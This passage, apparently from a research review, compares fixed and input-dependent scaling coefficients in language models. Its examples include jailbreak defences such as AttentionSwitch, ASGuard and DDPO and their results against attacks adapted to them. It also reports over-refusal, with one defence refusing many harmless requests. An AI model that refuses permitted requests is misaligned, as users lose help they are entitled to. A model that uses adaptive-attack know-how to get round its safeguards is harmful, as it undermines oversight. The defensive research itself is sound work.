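More parameters do not always help. Obidov and colleagues also tried gates that set a separate multiplier for every channel of a head. These rejected 96.21% of attacks, compared with 96.57% for gates with one multiplier per head. Their ASGuard baseline partially tests whether more parameters help with fixed coefficients, because it learns 128 constants per head in Llama, almost as many numbers as a gate. Trained on 30 prompts, ASGuard rejected an average of 79.5% of attacks, slightly fewer than the versions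 of AttentionSwitch with a single constant per head.

On OpenChat, by contrast, where the gap between single constants and gates is largest, ASGuard rejected 75.1% of attacks, closing about half of that gap. It also refused 14.8% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 5.6% for single constants. With 120 training prompts, ASGuard rejected 97.6% of attacks, but the model then answered only 70.8% of ordinary harmless requests. More constants per head can apparently stop attacks on this model, but they also make it answer fewer harmless requests, a problem the gates avoid.

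ASGuard is only a partial check because it also differs from AttentionSwitch in its choice of heads and its fine-tuning step. A matched test would train 128 constants per head on the heads that AttentionSwitch selects. Another test would keep the gates but feed each one the query from an unrelated prompt, so any advantage that remained could not come from adapting the coefficients to the input.

The learning rate may also have disadvantaged the constants. AdamW, the optimisation method in these experiments, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the gradient's size. Obidov and colleagues give a single learning rate, 0.002, for the scaling parameters. A gate's score adds up 128 weighted query entries and divides by $\sqrt{128}$, so when all the weights move in a helpful direction, the score can change about 11 times as much in one step as a single constant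 can. If the fixed versions used the same rate for the same number of steps, training may have ended before their coefficients reached the best values.

Undertrained constants would also explain why the fixed version gained between 10 and 13 points on every model, although the room for improvement ranged from 13 to 57 points. A sweep over learning rates would show how much of the gap between the two versions remains once the constants converge. The 35-point gap on OpenChat is unlikely to disappear entirely, but the average gap of 13.7 points probably overestimates what input dependence itself contributes.

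### DynScalar and fixed scalars on GPT-2

In 2024, Stoehr and colleagues made a similar comparison on whole blocks of GPT2-Small. They tested DynScalar, fixed scalars and steering vectors on the prompts about capital cities. The table gives each edit's average shortfall, where 0 means the intended answer always scored highest.

| Edit | Training prompts | New prompts, same wording | New wording |
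|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scalars | 0.99 | 1.57 | 2.66 |
| DynScalar | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| Steering vectors | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.16 |

DynScalar did far better than fixed scalars on the original wording. But each fixed scalar is tied to one token position, so when the wording changes, the scalar learned for the position of "London" may be applied to "capital" or "of". The last column is therefore a poor test of fixed coefficients in general, because most of the other methods use the same coefficient for a head at every position.

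Position cannot explain DynScalar's advantage over fixed scalars in the first two columns, where all the prompts follow one template. If anything, position should help the fixed scalars there, because they can treat each word of the template differently. Steering vectors are also constant, yet they beat DynScalar on both the training prompts and the new prompts with the same wording. An edit that ignores the input can evidently do this task well if it has enough parameters, so DynScalar's advantage may come from its flexibility.

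The results also come from a single choice of training settings. Fixed scalars did badly even on their training prompts but roughly matched steering vectors in the wider sweep of settings, which suggests that this choice hurt their performance.

### Steering vectors with a varying strength

Experiments on steering vectors can hold the direction of an edit fixed and vary only its strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, do this with a method called CLAS. It changes the residual stream $r$ after layer $\ell$ to

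$$r' = r + \big(u_\ell\cdot r + b_\ell\big)\,d_\ell,$$

where $d_\ell$ is an ordinary steering vector and $u_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are learned. Setting $u_\ell$ to zero turns the strength into a constant for that layer.

The tests of CLAS covered eleven tasks, including translation, step-by-step reasoning and refusal, on four models of up to 70 billion parameters. The strengths were learned from ten example replies per task. CLAS scored higher on average than the same vectors at a fixed strength, for every model and for all three ways of obtaining the vectors.

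Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), which multiplies an edit by a classifier's probability, did no better than a fixed strength in the same tests, so varying the strength is not enough by itself. DSAS learns to recognise a concept, and a search sets its overall strength. CLAS instead learns its strengths directly from the replies the model should produce.

Hsu and colleagues partly blame DSAS's result on its single overall strength for all layers. If they are right, some of CLAS's advantage may come from giving each layer its own strength, which constants can also do. The fixed baseline used one number for the whole model, chosen by grid search. Training a separate constant for each layer, with $u_\ell$ held at zero, would separate the effect of per-layer strengths from that of input dependence.

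In one demonstration, the language model had to produce a structured record with two rewritten versions of a text, one more positive and one more negative. Using a single sentiment vector per layer, CLAS pushed in opposite directions in the two fields and left the copied original text alone. No constant strength can do this, because it pushes both fields the same way. In the simple model, the ideal strengths for the two fields are equal and opposite, so the best constant is zero, which leaves the language model unedited.

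A constant can also fit poorly when the text changes. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports steering a model towards Chinese with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. A rule that picked the strength separately for each activation did better throughout, by a larger margin on text unlike the tuning data. The simple model predicts such a pattern, because a constant's loss rises by $\delta^2/2$ if the average ideal coefficient on new text differs by $\delta$ from the average on the tuning text. A gate avoids this extra loss as long as its signal still works on the new text.

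### Gates trained into the model

All of these experiments add coefficients to a model that has already been trained. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained models from scratch with a gate on each head's output. Their main tests used a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens.

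The gate multiplies a head's output by values between 0 and 1, which it computes by applying a sigmoid to learned combinations of the current token's activations. One version computes a single multiplier per head and another computes one per channel. A fixed gate, trained for comparison, uses one learned constant per channel. Perplexity, the main measure, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

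| Gate | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K | Average multiplier | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 | – | 46.7% |
| Fixed, per channel | 5.917 | 59.02 | 52.40 | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Input-dependent, per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| Input-dependent, per channel | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 | 0.116 | 4.8% |

The fixed gate improved perplexity a little under half as much as the per-head gate did. On GSM8K it scored half a point below the ungated model, a difference well within the noise for a test of that size.

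It is unclear why a fixed gate helps at all. Its sigmoid acts on a learned constant, not on the text, so the gate is just a set of constant multipliers that can be merged into the output projection. The model with the fixed gate can therefore compute nothing that the ungated model could not, although Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate helps by adding a nonlinearity. Either the gate changed the course of training, perhaps because every multiplier starts at 0.5, or the improvement is partly chance.

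By the same algebra, the ungated model is a good fixed baseline. Training adjusts its output projection, so it can already scale every channel of every head by whatever constant works best. The models in both rows without input dependence therefore have, in effect, fixed coefficients, and the input-dependent gates outperform both.

Parameter count doesn't explain the lower perplexity with per-head gates, which add 1.6 million parameters. Increasing the number of heads in each layer from 32 to 48 added 201 million parameters but reached a higher perplexity, 5.953. Four more expert subnetworks added 400 million and reached 5.964.

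Qiu and colleagues got about three quarters of the per-head gate's improvement from a simpler kind of input dependence. They divided each head's output by its own root mean square, which lowered perplexity to 5.847. This also multiplies the output by a coefficient that varies with the input, but the coefficient comes from a formula rather than from learning when a head is useful.

Gates also work better when they can shut a head almost completely. Restricting the per-channel multipliers to between 0.5 and 1 raised perplexity from 5.761 to 5.900. Unlike a fixed gate, an input-dependent gate can silence a head on tokens where it has nothing useful to contribute and open it on others. The head then no longer needs to attend to the first token instead, so attention to that token drops.

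The improvement was smaller in a conventional model with 1.7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the gated version's feed-forward blocks to keep the total size the same. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, perplexity was 6.180 without gates and 6.130 with them. The gates helped much more with long inputs. After both models were extended to inputs of 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on a long-context test at that length, and the ungated one scored 31.7.

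StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model with 196 billion parameters, uses per-head gates of this kind. In a trial with a 100-billion-parameter model, the gates averaged 64.4 over six benchmarks, compared with 62.5 for a "sink token", a learned extra slot that absorbs unneeded attention. StepFun describes the sink token as independent of the data, but its effect on a head may not be. If the slot adds nothing to the head's output, it multiplies that output by

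$$\frac{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the head's matching score for token $j$ and $b$ is the slot's constant score. This multiplier is close to 1 when some token matches the query well and smaller when none does. The trial would then compare a simple input-dependent coefficient with a more flexible one.

These results show that input-dependent coefficients are useful in a model trained with them. They are weaker evidence about steering an already trained model, because in these experiments every other weight could adapt to the gates during training.

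### A case where a fixed strength did better

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) found the opposite in *Control Reinforcement Learning*. At each generated token, a small network takes the residual stream as input and selects one of about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features. The method then adds that feature's direction at a fixed strength. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers or refusals of harmful requests.

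After training, they replaced the fixed strength with each of three varying ones. One was proportional to the length of the residual vector, one equaled the feature's natural activation, and one was proportional to a second network's estimate of how likely the reply was to earn a reward. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
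| Fixed | 49.75 | 55.65 |
| Length of the residual vector | 45.00 | 41.39 |
| Natural activation | 41.79 | 40.33 |
| Estimated reward | 43.93 | 41.47 |

Cho and colleagues give a convincing reason for the failure. The network had learned to choose features that work well at the fixed strength, so its choices no longer suited the strength once that was changed. The experiment therefore tests only whether one can swap in a varying strength after training, not whether a strength that varies during training works, as in AttentionSwitch and CLAS. Even the fixed-strength version depended on the input, since the choice of feature changed from token to token.

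The drop on GSM8K may also come from a difference in test setup. The unsteered model scored 54.6% in the main results, but an experiment on transferring features between tasks implies an unsteered score of about 41.3%. With each of the three varying strengths, the model scored within a point of this lower figure. The varying strengths may therefore have had almost no effect, in a test set up differently from the one that produced the 55.65% score.

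A fixed strength was also hard to improve on in this method. Changing it from 10 to 100 moved MMLU accuracy by only about 3 points, so even a perfect rule for varying the strength would improve accuracy little.

### Running costs

Fixed coefficients are easier to deploy because they can be merged into the model's weights, and the merged model runs on any software that could run the original. A gate needs extra code inside the attention computation. However, the merge is exact only if the coefficient is a constant that applies at every token. AttentionSwitch, for example, stops scaling when the reply begins, but a merged constant would keep scaling the heads during the reply.

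The gates take very little computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, they need about 26,000 multiplications per prompt token, while the whole model needs about 8 billion. Obidov and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 2.6%, from 196.93 to 202.07 milliseconds per sample.

Most of that difference probably does not come from the gates. The average combines models trained on 30 prompts with models trained on 120. With 30 prompts, the defended models averaged 196.1 milliseconds, slightly less than the undefended ones. Almost all of the extra time comes from Gemma-3 after training on 120 prompts, which took 646 milliseconds instead of 590, although its gates do the same amount of computation in both cases. Longer replies could explain the increase. ASGuard, whose finished model contains no scaling, averaged 202.46 milliseconds.

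Other ways of computing a coefficient take more time. The feature-picking network of Cho and colleagues added 8% to 9%, and causal route gating, which needs a gradient at every step, more than doubled the time per token. Qiu and colleagues report that their trained-in gates add less than 2%. The time added by an input-dependent coefficient therefore depends mainly on the signal it is computed from, and a dot product with a vector that the model has already computed adds almost none.

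AttentionSwitch also trains faster than LoRA. On the same hardware, training took an average of 63 seconds with 30 prompts and 295 seconds with 120, against 107 and 437 seconds for LoRA.

### Data and gate errors

A gate has to learn when to act, so it needs examples of cases where it should act and cases where it should not. Fifteen of each were enough for AttentionSwitch, and the mix of harmful examples mattered little. When Obidov and colleagues used only plain requests as the harmful examples, with no jailbreaks, it still rejected 96.4% of attacks across all nine types, so it evidently did not just learn to recognise the format of jailbreaks in its training set.

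More training data helped mostly where the gates had been weakest. Increasing the number of mixed training prompts from 30 to 120 raised the rejection rate for human-written jailbreaks from 73% to 99% on DeepSeek and from 74% to 94% on OpenChat. The four-way comparison of fixed and input-dependent coefficients used only 30 training prompts, so it is unclear how the gap changes with more data. Fixed coefficients have much less capacity to benefit from extra examples, but they may also have needed more training steps.

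Fixed coefficients are also more predictable than input-dependent ones on unfamiliar text. A constant applies the same multiplier to all text, so a developer can inspect the full list of multipliers before releasing the model. A gate can produce any value in its range on text unlike its training prompts. AttentionSwitch limits the size of each error by keeping every multiplier between 0.2 and 5, but moderate errors across many of the roughly 200 heads in Llama could still add up.

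### Attacks adapted to the defence

Obidov and colleagues also ran their two adaptive attacks against ASGuard and DDPO, a defence that adds a learned vector to the input of one layer without changing the attention heads. The table shows the share of attacks rejected, averaged over both attacks and all five models.

| Defence | Attacks rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.23 |
| ASGuard | 65.70 |
| DDPO | 79.45 |
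| AttentionSwitch | 85.23 |

Adaptation weakened the gates. With the same training data, AttentionSwitch let through about 5% of the ordinary versions of the two attacks and about 15% of the adapted versions. It still rejected more attacks than the undefended model in all ten combinations of model and attack.

AttentionSwitch's lead of almost 20 points over ASGuard is only weak evidence that input-dependent coefficients help, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The versions of AttentionSwitch with fixed coefficients were not tested against the adapted attacks. DDPO's result also shows that a defence can gain most of this robustness without scaling any heads.
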